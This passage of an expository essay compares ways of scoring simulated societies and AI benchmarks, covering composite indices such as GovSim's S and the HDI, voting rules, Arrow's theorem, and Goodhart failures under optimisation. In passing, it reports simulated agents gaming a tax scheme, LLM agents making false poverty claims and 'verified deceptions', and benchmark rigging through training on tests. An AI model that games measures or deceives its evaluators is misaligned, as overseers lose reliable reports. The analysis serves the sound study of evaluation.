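In an earlier version of the paper, *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020), the comparison between taxes also depended on which score was used in an experiment with people. Participants earned money under different tax systems. A tax designed by the planner scored about the same as the Saez tax on the equality–productivity trade-off but higher on the utilitarian measure. With simulated agents, that version reported a 16 per cent improvement in the trade-off over the Saez tax, a larger figure than in the 2021 version.

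These experiments compare one way of combining outcomes with another. The researchers reported equality and productivity separately, but they always trained the planner on a single number, so the results don't show whether separate measures would have worked better. High-earning agents learned to game the tax system by shifting income between years so that more of it fell into low tax brackets. This cut their tax bills, which is different from the planner gaming the score it was trained on.

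### GovSim's score S

Piatti and colleagues reported GovSim's metrics separately. Two years later, in *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) combined five of those metrics into one score, S. They tested how language-model agents behave when their instructions describe their relationships, for example by telling an agent that it likes or distrusts another. They compared many combinations of models, relationships and group structures, and used S to keep the comparison compact.

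S is a weighted arithmetic mean of five metrics. Shen and colleagues divided each metric by its theoretical maximum and oriented them all so that higher values are better. Survival time, survival rate (the share of runs that reach the full twelve months) and over-usage each have a weight of 2/8 because the researchers considered them direct measures of sustainability. Gain and equality each have a weight of 1/8.

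They sensibly left out GovSim's efficiency metric. In Piatti and colleagues' published results, efficiency is the gain per agent divided by 120, so including both metrics would have counted the same thing twice. But survival time and survival rate also overlap a good deal, and together they make up half of S. In a single run, lasting twelve months instead of eleven adds about 2 points out of 100 to S through survival time and another 25 through survival rate, before any change in the other metrics.

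S can be calculated for the models in the original GovSim study by taking 120 as the maximum gain per agent. Two of the older models come out almost level:

| Metric | Weight | GPT-4 | Qwen-110B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival time (months) | 2/8 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Survival rate | 2/8 | 6.7% | 20.0% |
| Over-usage (lower is better) | 2/8 | 27.1% | 47.0% |
| Gain per agent | 1/8 | 31.5 | 36.3 |
| Equality | 1/8 | 91.4% | 89.6% |
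| **S, out of 100** | | **42.7** | **42.6** |

The Qwen societies reached the end of the year three times as often as the GPT-4 societies, but their agents took too much in nearly half of their actions, compared with about a quarter for GPT-4. The two models have similar values of S, so S alone does not show these differences.

S also gives a fair number of points to complete failures. The Llama-3-70B societies all collapsed in the first month but score about 31, with nearly 27 of those points coming from equality and over-usage. A geometric mean of the same five metrics would be zero, because no run survived the year. That would reflect the failure, but every other model with a zero survival rate would also score zero, including Qwen-72B, whose runs sometimes lasted longer.

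The weights matter most when two models are close. In the original study, Claude 3 Opus ranks second on S with 63.3, just ahead of GPT-4-turbo with 63.0. With equal weights on the five metrics, GPT-4-turbo leads Opus by 65.0 to 64.7, though both gaps are far too small to mean much.

The main result of Shen and colleagues is less sensitive to these problems. They compared groups of three agents whose relationships were all positive with groups whose relationships were all negative. S was clearly higher with positive relationships in ten of twelve comparisons. For GPT-4.1, the difference was over 80 points with every type of relationship. Gain, equality and over-usage can together contribute at most 50 points, so survival must have improved considerably.

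Smaller differences are harder to interpret. In one set of tests, the researchers told five LLaMA-3.3-70B agents that some pairs among them responded favourably to each other's opinions and proposals. S was 41.0, 27.2 or 0.3 points higher than without these instructions, depending on which pairs they covered. The rise of 27.2 could come mostly from more runs reaching the twelfth month, or from a broad improvement across the metrics. The rise of 0.3 could mean that very little changed, or that an improvement on one metric offset a decline on another. Publishing the five metrics alongside S would show which explanation is right in each case.

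### The Human Development Index

The Human Development Index (HDI), which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published since 1990, combines a country's life expectancy, education and income per person into one score. Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* lists the current ranges, including 20 to 85 years for life expectancy and $100 to $75,000 for income. The index uses a logarithmic scale for income, so doubling a country's income adds the same amount to its income score whether the country is rich or poor.

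UNDP changed the aggregation rule in 2010. Anand (2018), in *Recasting Human Development Measures*, gives the two formulas, where L, E and Y are the normalised scores for life expectancy, education and income:

Old HDI = (L + E + Y) / 3

New HDI = (L × E × Y)^(1/3)

The old HDI formula assumed perfect substitutability, or full compensation. Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, explained the change on behalf of UNDP's Human Development Report Office, where he was head of research. Critics had objected for years that the value of improving a dimension did not depend on how low it already was. The new formula gives more credit for improvements in dimensions where a country scores lower.

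Any composite score that includes both income and life expectancy implies an exchange rate between them, which is the extra income that would keep the score constant if life expectancy fell by one year. *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index* (Ravallion, 2011) calculated this rate for each country under the new formula. In Zimbabwe, the poorest country in the data, a year of life expectancy was worth $0.51 of annual income per person. In the richest countries it was worth about $9,000. A policy that shortened life expectancy in Zimbabwe by a year but raised average annual income by 52 cents would therefore have increased the country's score.

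The algebra shows where such a low figure comes from. For small changes, the two formulas put these values on an extra year of life:

- Arithmetic mean: income × ln(highest income / lowest income) / (highest life expectancy − lowest life expectancy)
- Geometric mean: income × ln(income / lowest income) / (life expectancy − lowest life expectancy)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and "highest" and "lowest" are the ends of the ranges. The table applies both formulas to three invented countries, using today's ranges.

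| Income per person | Life expectancy | Value of a year, arithmetic mean | Value of a year, geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | 50 | $11 | $0.35 |
| $1,000 | 60 | $102 | $58 |
| $50,000 | 80 | $5,092 | $5,179 |

Under the arithmetic mean, a year of life is worth about 10 per cent of income everywhere. Under the geometric mean, it is worth about the same in the rich country but almost nothing in the poorest one, where income is barely above the bottom of the range. The income score there is close to zero, so even a tiny rise in income increases it by a large proportion. The geometric mean is designed to give the greatest priority to the dimension closest to zero. The result therefore depends heavily on where the bottom of the income range is set, and most readers of the index never see that number.

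Ravallion (2012), in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*, found that the index's switch to a geometric mean lowered the value of a year of life in all but eight of 169 countries. Changing the ranges alone would not have lowered it as much, though different ranges would have softened the effect of the new formula. The new index had the opposite problem with schooling, valuing an extra year at many times its economic return.

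Rodríguez replied that these figures should not be read as the value of a life. In his view, the HDI measures capabilities, roughly what people are able to do and be, and societies may value other things too. He argued that the figures differ greatly between countries because extra income does little for people's capabilities in rich countries.

Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, responded to this defence that UNDP had changed the formula because it disliked perfect substitutability, which is itself a matter of trade-offs, so it could hardly dismiss the new formula's trade-offs as irrelevant. He agreed that the old formula needed to change, but argued that an alternative by the economist Satya Chakravarty would have relaxed perfect substitutability with less objectionable results.

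Ravallion has the stronger argument. An index may well measure only capabilities, but its formula still determines how much life expectancy a country can lose for a given gain in income without its score falling. UNDP can defend or change that rate, but can't remove it by calling the index a measure of capabilities.

The new formula changed the overall results less than it changed the trade-offs. Rodríguez calculated that sub-Saharan Africa's average HDI was 62.3 per cent of the world average under the new formula and would have been 64.1 per cent under the old one. Ravallion, however, considered the reduction substantial for many countries with low scores. *Functionings, Capabilities and the 2010 Human Development Index* compared the new HDI with the alternatives based on Chakravarty's work and found that all the methods ranked countries similarly.

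A later paper, *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution*, concluded that Chakravarty's indices have more sensible trade-offs but the HDI produces more sensible rankings. Which matters more depends on how people use the index. Someone comparing countries mainly needs a sensible ranking, while a government trying to raise its own score has a reason to act on the trade-offs.

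## Comparing societies without a combined score

Any formula that merges dimensions sets a rate for trading one against another, which is what Ravallion and UNDP argued about. An evaluator can still compare societies without committing to one. Some comparisons need no rate, and for the rest the evaluator can use rankings alone or try a range of rates.

### Pareto dominance

One profile *Pareto-dominates* another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. The *Pareto front* is the set of profiles that no other profile dominates.

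Society A scores 0.90 on output, 0.30 on equality and 0.90 on survival. B scores 0.65 on all three, and C scores 0.99, 0.95 and 0.10. A scores higher than B on output and survival but lower on equality. C scores higher than both on output and equality but lower on survival. No society dominates another, so all three are on the Pareto front. A fourth society with 0.60 on everything would not be, because B dominates it.

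One society dominates another if it scores at least as well on every dimension and better on at least one. Any composite score that rises with every dimension ranks the dominating society higher, whatever the weights. GPT-4o dominated every other model in GovSim's main comparison.

But dominance does not depend on how large the differences are. A society with an output of 1.00, an equality of 0 and a survival of 0.01 would also be on the front, because none of the others quite matches its output.

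### How often one society dominates another

Dominance also becomes rare as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose that two societies are equally likely to be ahead on each of k dimensions, that the dimensions are independent, and that ties never happen. One society is ahead on all k dimensions with probability (1/2)^k, and so is the other. Both can't happen at once, so the chance that either dominates is

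2 × (1/2)^k = 2^(1−k)

Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) derive this result in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* and note that positive correlation between dimensions makes dominance more likely and negative correlation less likely. The effect can be large, as the last column of the table shows. That column assumes normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of dimensions, which gives a 2/(k + 1) chance of dominance.

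| Dimensions | Chance of dominance, independent | Chance of dominance, correlation of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 3 | 25% | 50% |
| 4 | 12.5% | 40% |
| 7 | 1.6% | 25% |
| 11 | 0.1% | 17% |

At the other extreme, if the society that leads on one of two dimensions always trails on the other, neither society can dominate.

Even when many systems are compared, most of them can be on the Pareto front if there are enough dimensions. Allmendinger and colleagues generated artificial problems with 1,024 possible solutions each. Fewer than 5 per cent of the solutions were on the front with two objectives, about half with seven, and over 99 per cent with twenty.

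None of the five worlds in the earlier Emergence World table dominates another on the measures that have a value for every world, even if more exploration, tool use, writing and law-making all count as better. The Gemini world would dominate the short-lived Grok world, except that the Grok world had one fewer verified deception.

### Treating dimensions as voters

An evaluator who wants a full ranking but distrusts the scales can rank the societies on each dimension and use only those rankings. Measurements in months, tons and percentages then don't have to be converted to a common scale. Methods for combining the rankings come from *social choice theory*, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, with dimensions in place of voters and societies in place of candidates.

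| Dimension | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | C | A | B |
| Equality | C | B | A |
| Survival | A | B | C |

Under *pairwise majority*, one society beats another if it is ahead on more dimensions. C beats A and B by two dimensions to one, and A beats B by the same margin, so the ranking is C, A, B. On each dimension, the *Borda count* gives a society one point for every society below it. C gets 4 points, A gets 3 and B gets 2, which is the same ranking.

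So both methods choose the society that collapsed after a tenth of the run. They would make the same choice whether C's survival was 0.64 or 0.01, because they use only the order of the scores. Ignoring the size of the differences is a serious weakness when one of the dimensions is whether the society still exists.

Rankings don't get rid of weights either, because choosing which dimensions to count is a way of weighting them. If the evaluator splits survival into two measures, as GovSim does with survival time and survival rate, and both give the same order, then A gets 5 Borda points and C still has 4. A now wins, although nothing about the societies has changed.

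### Arrow's theorem

A small change to B breaks pairwise majority altogether. If B's equality rises from 0.65 to 0.96, just above C's, then:

- C beats A on output and equality.
- A beats B on output and survival.
- B beats C on equality and survival.

Each society now loses to one of the others, so there is no winner. The Marquis de Condorcet described this kind of cycle in 1785.

Cycles also occur in real data. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) looked at results for older language models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. In formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity. They searched for such cycles and found at least one in 51 of the 57 subjects. But pairwise majority gave a consistent ranking for about 94 per cent of the combinations of models and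 metrics they tested, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings. The ranking was always consistent with three measures of accuracy, and was consistent in 81 per cent of cases with one measure of accuracy and two of efficiency.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority voting. Suppose that there are at least three societies and at least two dimensions, and that a rule uses only the order on each dimension. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

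- **Social ordering:** the rule ranks every pair of societies, with ties allowed, and never produces a cycle.
- **Universal domain:** it works for every possible combination of orders.
- **Weak Pareto:** if one society is ahead of another on every dimension, it is ahead overall.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the overall order of two societies depends only on how each dimension orders those two.
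- **Non-dictatorship:** no single dimension always decides the overall order whenever it separates two societies.

Pairwise majority ranks one society above another if it does better on more dimensions, but this can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. Ranking by survival and using the other dimensions only to break ties avoids cycles, but it makes survival a "dictator", meaning that the other dimensions have no effect whenever two societies differ on survival. Pareto dominance ranks one society above another only if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. It never produces a cycle, but it leaves many pairs unranked. The Borda count gives each society points for its rank on each dimension and adds them up, so adding or removing a third society can reverse the order of the other two.

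Suppose we add two more societies to A, B and C. One scores 0.60 on output, 0.20 on equality and 0.50 on survival, and the other scores 0.55, 0.15 and 0.40. A and B each dominate both new societies.

| Society | Borda points among three | Borda points among five |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 9 |
| B | 2 | 8 |
| C | 4 | 8 |

A overtakes C because the newcomers finish between them on survival. Two societies that nobody would choose have changed the winner.

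One way around the theorem is to give up universal domain and check whether the data have a helpful structure. Gordienko and colleagues test for several such structures, including *single-peakedness*, which for three systems means that at least one of them never comes last on any dimension. With an odd number of dimensions, this guarantees a consistent majority ranking. The condition is sufficient but not necessary: A, B and C fail it because each comes last on one dimension, yet their majority ranking is consistent. If the ranking contains a cycle and no system beats all the others, the researchers recommend shortlisting the smallest group whose members each beat every system outside it.

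Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to composite scores because they use the size of differences as well as their order. But using size requires someone to decide how the scales compare. If they take the ranges from the data, adding a society can change which one ranks first, as in the previous section.

### Voting rules on real results

In *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, Zhang and Hardt (2024) studied how much these problems matter in practice for benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for AI models. They treated each test as a voter and measured diversity, which is how much the ranking of the models differs between tests, and sensitivity, which is how far the final ranking can shift after a change that shouldn't matter. For benchmarks that average scores, they randomised some of the answer keys, which narrows the gaps between models but should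 preserve their order. For benchmarks that count wins, they added weaker models to a comparison of the top fifth.

More diverse benchmarks were more sensitive. The correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.77 or 0.96 for the seven benchmarks that average scores and 0.50 or 0.61 for the eleven that count wins, depending on how the researchers measured the shift. The sensitivity measurements are close to worst cases, because an algorithm searched for the most disruptive change. Still, in over half of the benchmarks that count wins, the algorithm could move some model by at least half the length of the ranking.

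Peace was worth adding as a dimension in the commons game because it moved differently from efficiency. But dimensions that rank simulated societies differently also make a combined ranking fragile. A profile avoids this problem only because it has no combined ranking.

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues are more optimistic about voting in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023). They applied nine voting methods to the scores of eight learning agents on 54 Atari games. No two games produced the same ranking of the agents, but all nine methods put Rainbow first. A3C ranked between second and fifth, depending on the method. It did best under methods that reward first places, because it won many games outright.

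The researchers also compared the guarantees each method offers. An evaluator might want any system that beats every other head to head to win, and might also want a system that wins on two separate batches of tests to win when the batches are merged. No method that always gives a definite answer can guarantee both. Lanctot and colleagues therefore favour *maximal lotteries*, which give each system a probability of being chosen. C would get a probability of 1 in the original example, and each society would get one third once B's equality rises to 0.96.

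In another test, Lanctot and colleagues used 28,049 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player game of negotiation, to predict the order of finish in 3,000 others. Some voting methods predicted better than Elo, the rating system used in chess, but the Borda count predicted worse. This is decent evidence that voting can identify strong players. The test provides little evidence on whether voting across output, equality and survival identifies the better society, because every voter was a game of Diplomacy. Lanctot and colleagues acknowledge that their approach ignores the size of differences, which may contain useful information.

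The choice of rule also affects how hard a ranking is to rig. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tests a developer would have to include in a model's training to put that model first. On a benchmark with 24 tests and 4,507 models, the median was 12 tests under pairwise majority, 13 under the arithmetic mean and 22 under the mean win rate. The mean win rate ranks models in the same order as the Borda count when there are no ties. The calculation assumes that training on a test puts the model first on that test and doesn't help it on any other.

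So the rule that was hardest to manipulate is also one where adding weak entrants can change the results. Like the other voting studies here, the study compares ways of combining tests and has no condition that keeps them separate. A voting rule doesn't need a common scale, but it still produces one ranking, so these methods are more like composite scores than profiles.

### Trying a range of weights

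An evaluator can also keep the sizes of the differences, try many sets of weights, and report only the rankings that hold under all of them. People who can't agree on exact weights may still agree that each dimension should count for between a quarter and two fifths of the total.

With the arithmetic mean, A ranks above B whenever the weight on equality is below about 0.42, and B ranks above C whenever the weight on survival is above about 0.38. The table shows which rankings hold for every set of weights that fits the description.

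| Weights allowed | Rankings that always hold |
|---|---|
| Any | None |
| Each between 0.25 and 0.40 | A above B |
| Survival at least 0.40 | B above C |
| Survival at least 0.40, the others at least 0.25 | A above B above C |

This is much more informative than saying that the answer depends on the weights. Someone who gives survival at least 0.40 and the other two at least 0.25 each doesn't need to choose exact weights, because the order is always A, B, C. If each weight is between 0.25 and 0.40, only C's position is in doubt, so further discussion can focus on how much survival matters compared with equality.

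C comes first under about 48 per cent of all possible sets of weights, A under 47 per cent and B under 5 per cent. Counting this way means treating every set of weights as equally reasonable, which few people would accept, so the table is a safer basis for comparison.

The formula needs testing as well as the weights. A scores higher than B under the arithmetic mean whenever each weight is between 0.25 and 0.40, but B scores higher under the geometric mean with equal weights. An evaluator who considers both formulas acceptable can't rank A above B.

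### The case for a single number

Some researchers would say that comparing societies without a combined score avoids the issue. The *reward hypothesis* in reinforcement learning is that any goal amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward. In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton went further and argued that maximising reward is enough to produce intelligence. They acknowledged that agents have several objectives but thought that a single reward could represent a weighted combination of them.

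Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out what someone's preferences must look like for the reward hypothesis to be true. They start from four conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, which apply to outcomes that may involve chance:

- **Completeness:** for any two outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
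- **Independence:** someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to the same coin toss between B and C.
- **Continuity:** if B lies between A and C in preference, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Anyone whose preferences meet all four conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of one number. Bowling and colleagues add a fifth condition, about how preferences respond to delay, that lets the number be split into a reward for each step.

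The most practical argument on this side for an evaluator is that inconsistent trade-offs are wasteful. Suppose a designer gives up 0.10 of output to gain 0.05 of survival in one decision but refuses, in another, to give up 0.05 of output to gain 0.10 of survival. If the effects simply add up, reversing both decisions would leave the society with 0.05 more output and 0.05 more survival. A fixed exchange rate between output and survival prevents this kind of mistake.

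Publishing a formula also lets others criticize it. Ravallion could calculate what the Human Development Index implied about the value of a year of life because UNDP had published its formula. Someone who picks A over C from the profiles also makes a trade-off. If their judgment amounts to a weighted mean with equal weights on output and equality, the choice implies a weight of more than about 0.32 on survival. Nobody else can check or dispute that weight because it was never stated.

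### The case against

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied to Silver and colleagues that an agent should keep its objectives separate. One of their objections is that a weighted sum can't select every reasonable compromise. If B scored 0.55 on everything instead of 0.65, neither A nor C would dominate it, but for any set of weights, one of them would have a higher weighted mean. This is a good objection to weighted sums but not to single numbers in general, since ranking by the lowest score would still put B first.

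They also point out that some preferences cannot be expressed as a single score, such as ranking societies by survival and considering output only when survival is exactly equal. If both can take any value on a continuous scale, no single score can reproduce that ranking, because even the smallest difference in survival must outweigh any difference in output.

A floor on an average can cause a similar problem. Suppose an evaluator wants the highest average output, provided that average survival is at least 0.40. B meets the floor and C doesn't, so the evaluator prefers B. Now suppose that half of all runs turn out like A, and the evaluator chooses between B and C for the other half. With B, output and survival both average 0.775. With C, output averages 0.945 and survival averages 0.50. Both options meet the floor, so the evaluator now prefers C for its higher output. This reversal violates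 independence. Bowling and colleagues give a similar example and accept that such goals don't fit the reward hypothesis. A floor that applies to each run separately does fit, because any run below the floor can score zero.

Preferences may also be unknown or may change. Vamplew and colleagues argue that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost at once when its priorities change, whereas an agent that has learned only from their total can't. They add that any decision affecting several groups of people involves several objectives.

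Completeness is questionable for a different reason. As Bowling and colleagues note, having no preference is not the same as being indifferent, and some versions of the theory drop this condition. If A's output rises by 0.01, someone who was indifferent between A and C should now prefer A, but someone who doesn't know how to compare a long-lived unequal society with a short-lived equal one may still not know.

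### From an agent's reward to a report on a society

Much of this dispute is about agents, and not all of it applies to reports. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks can't be expressed by any reward that depends only on the agent's most recent experience. One such task requires the agent to take different actions in two places but lets it choose which action to take in each. A score for a society doesn't have this limitation, because the researcher calculates it after the run and can use everything that happened. Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology that hunger, thirst and pain are separate drives in animals. That may be a reason to give agents several rewards, but it isn't relevant to how to describe a society.

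The argument from consistency applies only partly to reports, because it concerns one person making choices. Bowling and colleagues extend it to a designer whose goals differ from what the agent can observe, but the designer is still one person. A report may have many readers whose preferences are each consistent but who weigh the dimensions differently, and no single score can represent them all. Also, an agent must act at every step, but a researcher can describe A and C accurately without saying which is better.

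An evaluator who has to act on the results, however, by picking one society's rules to use or training agents to improve the outcome, can't leave A and C unranked. That evaluator has good reason to state a formula, or at least a range of weights, before seeing the results.

The argument from changing preferences applies here almost unchanged, and it is a reason to publish the profile whether or not there is also a score. GPT-4 and Qwen-110B have almost the same value of Shen and colleagues' score S, so a reader who cares mainly about reaching the end of the year needs the separate metrics to choose between them.

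## How measures fail when they are optimised

Optimising a proxy can break its link to the goal. This is called a Goodhart failure, and it can affect a profile of separate scores as well as a single score. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people rely on it for control.

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four types that often occur together: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. The analysis covers one metric at a time. A footnote says that several metrics follow "similar dynamics" but doesn't work them out, so the value of a second measure has to be assessed separately for each type.

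### Regressional failure

Regressional failure comes from noise. A proxy equals the goal plus some error, so the option with the highest proxy score tends to have a large error too. Suppose a researcher tries a hundred sets of rules for a simulated fishery, runs each once, and keeps the set whose society lasted longest. That society probably lasted longest partly because its rules were good and partly because the run was lucky.

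Suppose that the goal and the error are both normally distributed with variance 1, and that the error is independent of the goal. If the proxy reads one unit above average, then

Expected gain in the goal = variance of goal / (variance of goal + variance of error) = 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5

Half of the apparent improvement is error. Now suppose the researcher averages n proxies for the same goal, each with an error variance of 1, and that each pair of errors has a correlation of r. The average has an error variance of

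(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

With four proxies and independent errors, the variance of the average error is 0.25, so a reading of one unit implies an expected gain of 1/1.25 = 0.8. If the errors correlate at 0.5, the variance rises to 0.625 and the expected gain falls to about 0.62.

| Score | Expected gain per unit of score | Expected goal of the top scorer among 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One proxy | 0.50 | 1.77 |
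| Average of four, errors correlated at 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.97 |
| Average of four, independent errors | 0.80 | 2.24 |
| Perfect measure | 1.00 | 2.51 |

The last column is the fairer comparison, because a reading of one unit is rarer for an average than for a single proxy.

Averaging can't remove an error that all the proxies share. If the errors correlate at 0.5, even a thousand proxies can't raise the expected gain above 0.67. Measures from the same run share that run's random variation, so adding runs may help more than adding measures. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) applies the same reasoning to AI training, specifically to the gap between a measure's value on a sample and its value on the whole population.

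The gain in the table comes from averaging four proxies into one score. This is a reason to take several measures but not to report them separately, since readers given four separate figures benefit only if they combine them. The calculation also assumes that all four proxies measure the same goal. Output, equality and survival are different dimensions, and averaging them doesn't make the measurement of any of them more accurate.

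### Extremal failure

A proxy that tracks the goal well in ordinary conditions can track it badly in extreme ones. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this happens. A simplified formula may fit the cases people have seen but become inaccurate outside them, or the system itself may behave differently past some point.

GovSim's lake has such a point. Suppose the lake starts full and the group takes a fixed quota every month, or whatever remains if that is less.

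| Monthly quota (tons) | Total catch over 12 months (tons) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 360 |
| 40 | 480 |
| 50 | 600 |
| 51 | 293 |
| 60 | 160 |
| 100 | 100 |

For monthly quotas of up to 50 tons, the first month's catch perfectly predicts the year's total. At 51 tons, the fish no longer fully replace themselves, and the lake is empty after six months. A researcher who had only seen quotas up to 50 tons and selected societies for a large first catch would pick one of the worst available.

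A second measure helps if it responds to a change that the first one misses. Under the 51-ton quota, the catch stays at 51 tons for five months, but the stock at the start of each month falls from 100 tons to 98, 94, 86, 70 and 38. Reporting the stock alongside the catch would give several months' warning. A measure of equality would not, because agents can take equal shares until the lake is empty.

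Manheim (2018), in *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, describes several groups that each fish their own region and see only the local fish. The whole fish population collapses once their combined catch passes a threshold. A single measure of the total stock would be more useful than a separate catch figure for every region, because the regional figures could all look healthy, however many there were.

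### Causal failure

In a causal failure, an intervention changes the connection between the proxy and the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of someone who uses wind measurements to decide where to build windmills. Enough windmills in one area will alter the wind, so the measurements will no longer apply.

The peace score in the commons game could fail in this way if a researcher took a high score as a sign that agents were showing restraint. Removing the time-out beam would immediately raise the score to its maximum, but without the beam the agents often ran out of apples.

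Measuring sustainability as well would reveal this mistake, because removing the beam improves the peace score without improving the harvest. A second measure is less useful when the intervention raises both measures in the same way. In Emergence World, an instruction to write a public post from every building would increase both public writing and exploration, without necessarily improving anything else about the town.

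Manheim and Garrabrant discuss a similar case in schools. If a teacher trains students in general test-taking skills, their scores on two different tests may rise, but the scores will probably become less correlated, because differences in test-taking skill no longer affect both. An evaluator who keeps the scores separate can notice the weaker correlation, while a composite would show only the rise.

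### Adversarial failure

Adversarial failure involves someone whose goal differs from the evaluator's. That person may exploit a metric the evaluator already uses, or the evaluator may create the problem by rewarding results. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second case a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that British authorities in colonial India offered a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them.

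Tax avoidance by agents in the AI Economist is an example from a simulated society. The simulation taxed each year's income separately, and the planner's rates were lower in some higher brackets, so agents could pay less by concentrating their income in one year. If the rate is 40 per cent on the first 100 coins and 20 per cent above that, an agent that earns 100 coins in each of two years pays 80 coins in total. If it earns 200 in one year and nothing in the other, it pays 60.

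Zheng and colleagues compared the tax that the highest-skilled agent owed with the tax it would have owed on its average income. Average income is a useful second measure because moving money between years doesn't change it. Despite this gaming, the planner still beat the other tax systems on equality multiplied by productivity.

A second measure helps against an adversary if the same trick can't raise both measures. It helps much less if both rely on records that the adversary can falsify or withhold, as in Manheim's "input spoofing" and "filtering" cases. Emergence World's credit records exposed false claims of poverty, but more measures based on the agents' statements about themselves would have added little. Agents can also respond to several measures by putting their effort into whichever is easiest to raise, so the benefit of adding measures depends on how agents adapt.

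### When errors have heavy tails

In the regressional calculation, a higher score always implies a somewhat higher goal. That result depends on normally distributed errors, which are almost never enormous. A *heavy-tailed* distribution produces extreme values much more often. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) examines what happens under different distributions when someone selects only the highest scores. Its main results assume that the error is independent of the goal.

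| Goal | Error | Expected goal as selection becomes stricter |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Between 0 and 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Between 0 and 1 | Power law (heavy tail) | Rises, then falls back to its average without selection |
| Power law | Power law with a much lighter tail than the goal | Keeps rising |

The third row is the surprising one. If the goal value can't exceed 1 and the threshold for selection is 50, every candidate that passes needs an error of at least 49. Candidates with low goal values need slightly larger errors to pass. Under a power law, larger errors also tend to exceed the required amount by more, so among the candidates that pass, those with the lowest goal values tend to score slightly higher. As the threshold rises further, the goal value makes almost no difference to which candidates pass, and the average goal value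 among them returns to what random choice would give.

In this case, optimisation is harmful only compared with stopping earlier. It can be worse than random choice only if the error depends on the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an example in which worse outcomes have heavier-tailed errors and the expected value of the goal falls without limit as optimisation increases.

They also suggest a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when errors have heavy tails. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, choosing from less than about the top half can be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is about the top 14 per cent, and safely choosing the top 1 per cent requires a correlation of 0.99995. These figures are approximate, but they are a good reason not to assume that a high correlation in ordinary runs makes it safe to optimise hard.

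A small simulation in the same paper has a feedback loop like those common in simulated societies. A recommendation algorithm shows content to a user whose tastes drift towards what they have already seen, and the proxy underestimates the drift. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and the goal had a correlation of 0.8. But the version with the highest proxy score scored only 986 on the goal, while the best version scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't claim that this simple example is compelling evidence about real systems.

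Some outcome metrics are more prone to large errors than others. Equality and survival run from 0 to 1, which limits how far off they can be. The number of public posts in a town has no upper limit, so one agent stuck in a loop could add thousands.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the assumption that a proxy's errors are independent of the goal. They call the effect *benign* if the proxy loses its correlation with the goal among top scorers but the goal still rises to its maximum. It is *weak* if the expected goal stays below its maximum, and *strong* if the goal falls to its minimum. When the goal and the errors are both normally distributed, the effect is benign, even if the two are correlated, provided the goal varies more than the error.

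They also studied a heavy-tailed case in which large errors tend to accompany low values of the goal. This case produces the strong form, and the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. In one setting, doubling an already high threshold cuts the expected goal to about a quarter, while with a lighter tail the same doubling can cut it to about a sixteenth. The danger therefore depends on how the error and the goal are linked as well as on the weight of the tail.

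Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining several proxies could make optimisation safer, but leave this for future work. If the proxies' errors are independent and heavy-tailed, averaging them makes extreme values rarer, but the tail stays just as heavy because one enormous error can still dominate the average. The median of three such proxies is much safer. If each error has a 1 in 1,000 chance of exceeding some high level, the median error exceeds it only about 3 times in a million, because at least two of the three errors must exceed it.

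The median is still a composite score. Someone who saw the three proxies separately could get similar protection by distrusting one that disagreed sharply with the other two, but only if all three were meant to measure the same thing.

### Training on a proxy reward

Training optimises a measure more gradually than choosing among finished runs does. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested how often this gradual optimisation leads to a Goodhart failure. They created small environments, such as grids and trees, and gave each a random "true" reward. They made proxies by blending the true reward with another random one, then optimised an agent's behaviour for each proxy with increasing pressure. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell, which is the Goodhart failure. The percentage depends on the environments and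 proxies they chose, so it isn't an estimate for AI training in general.

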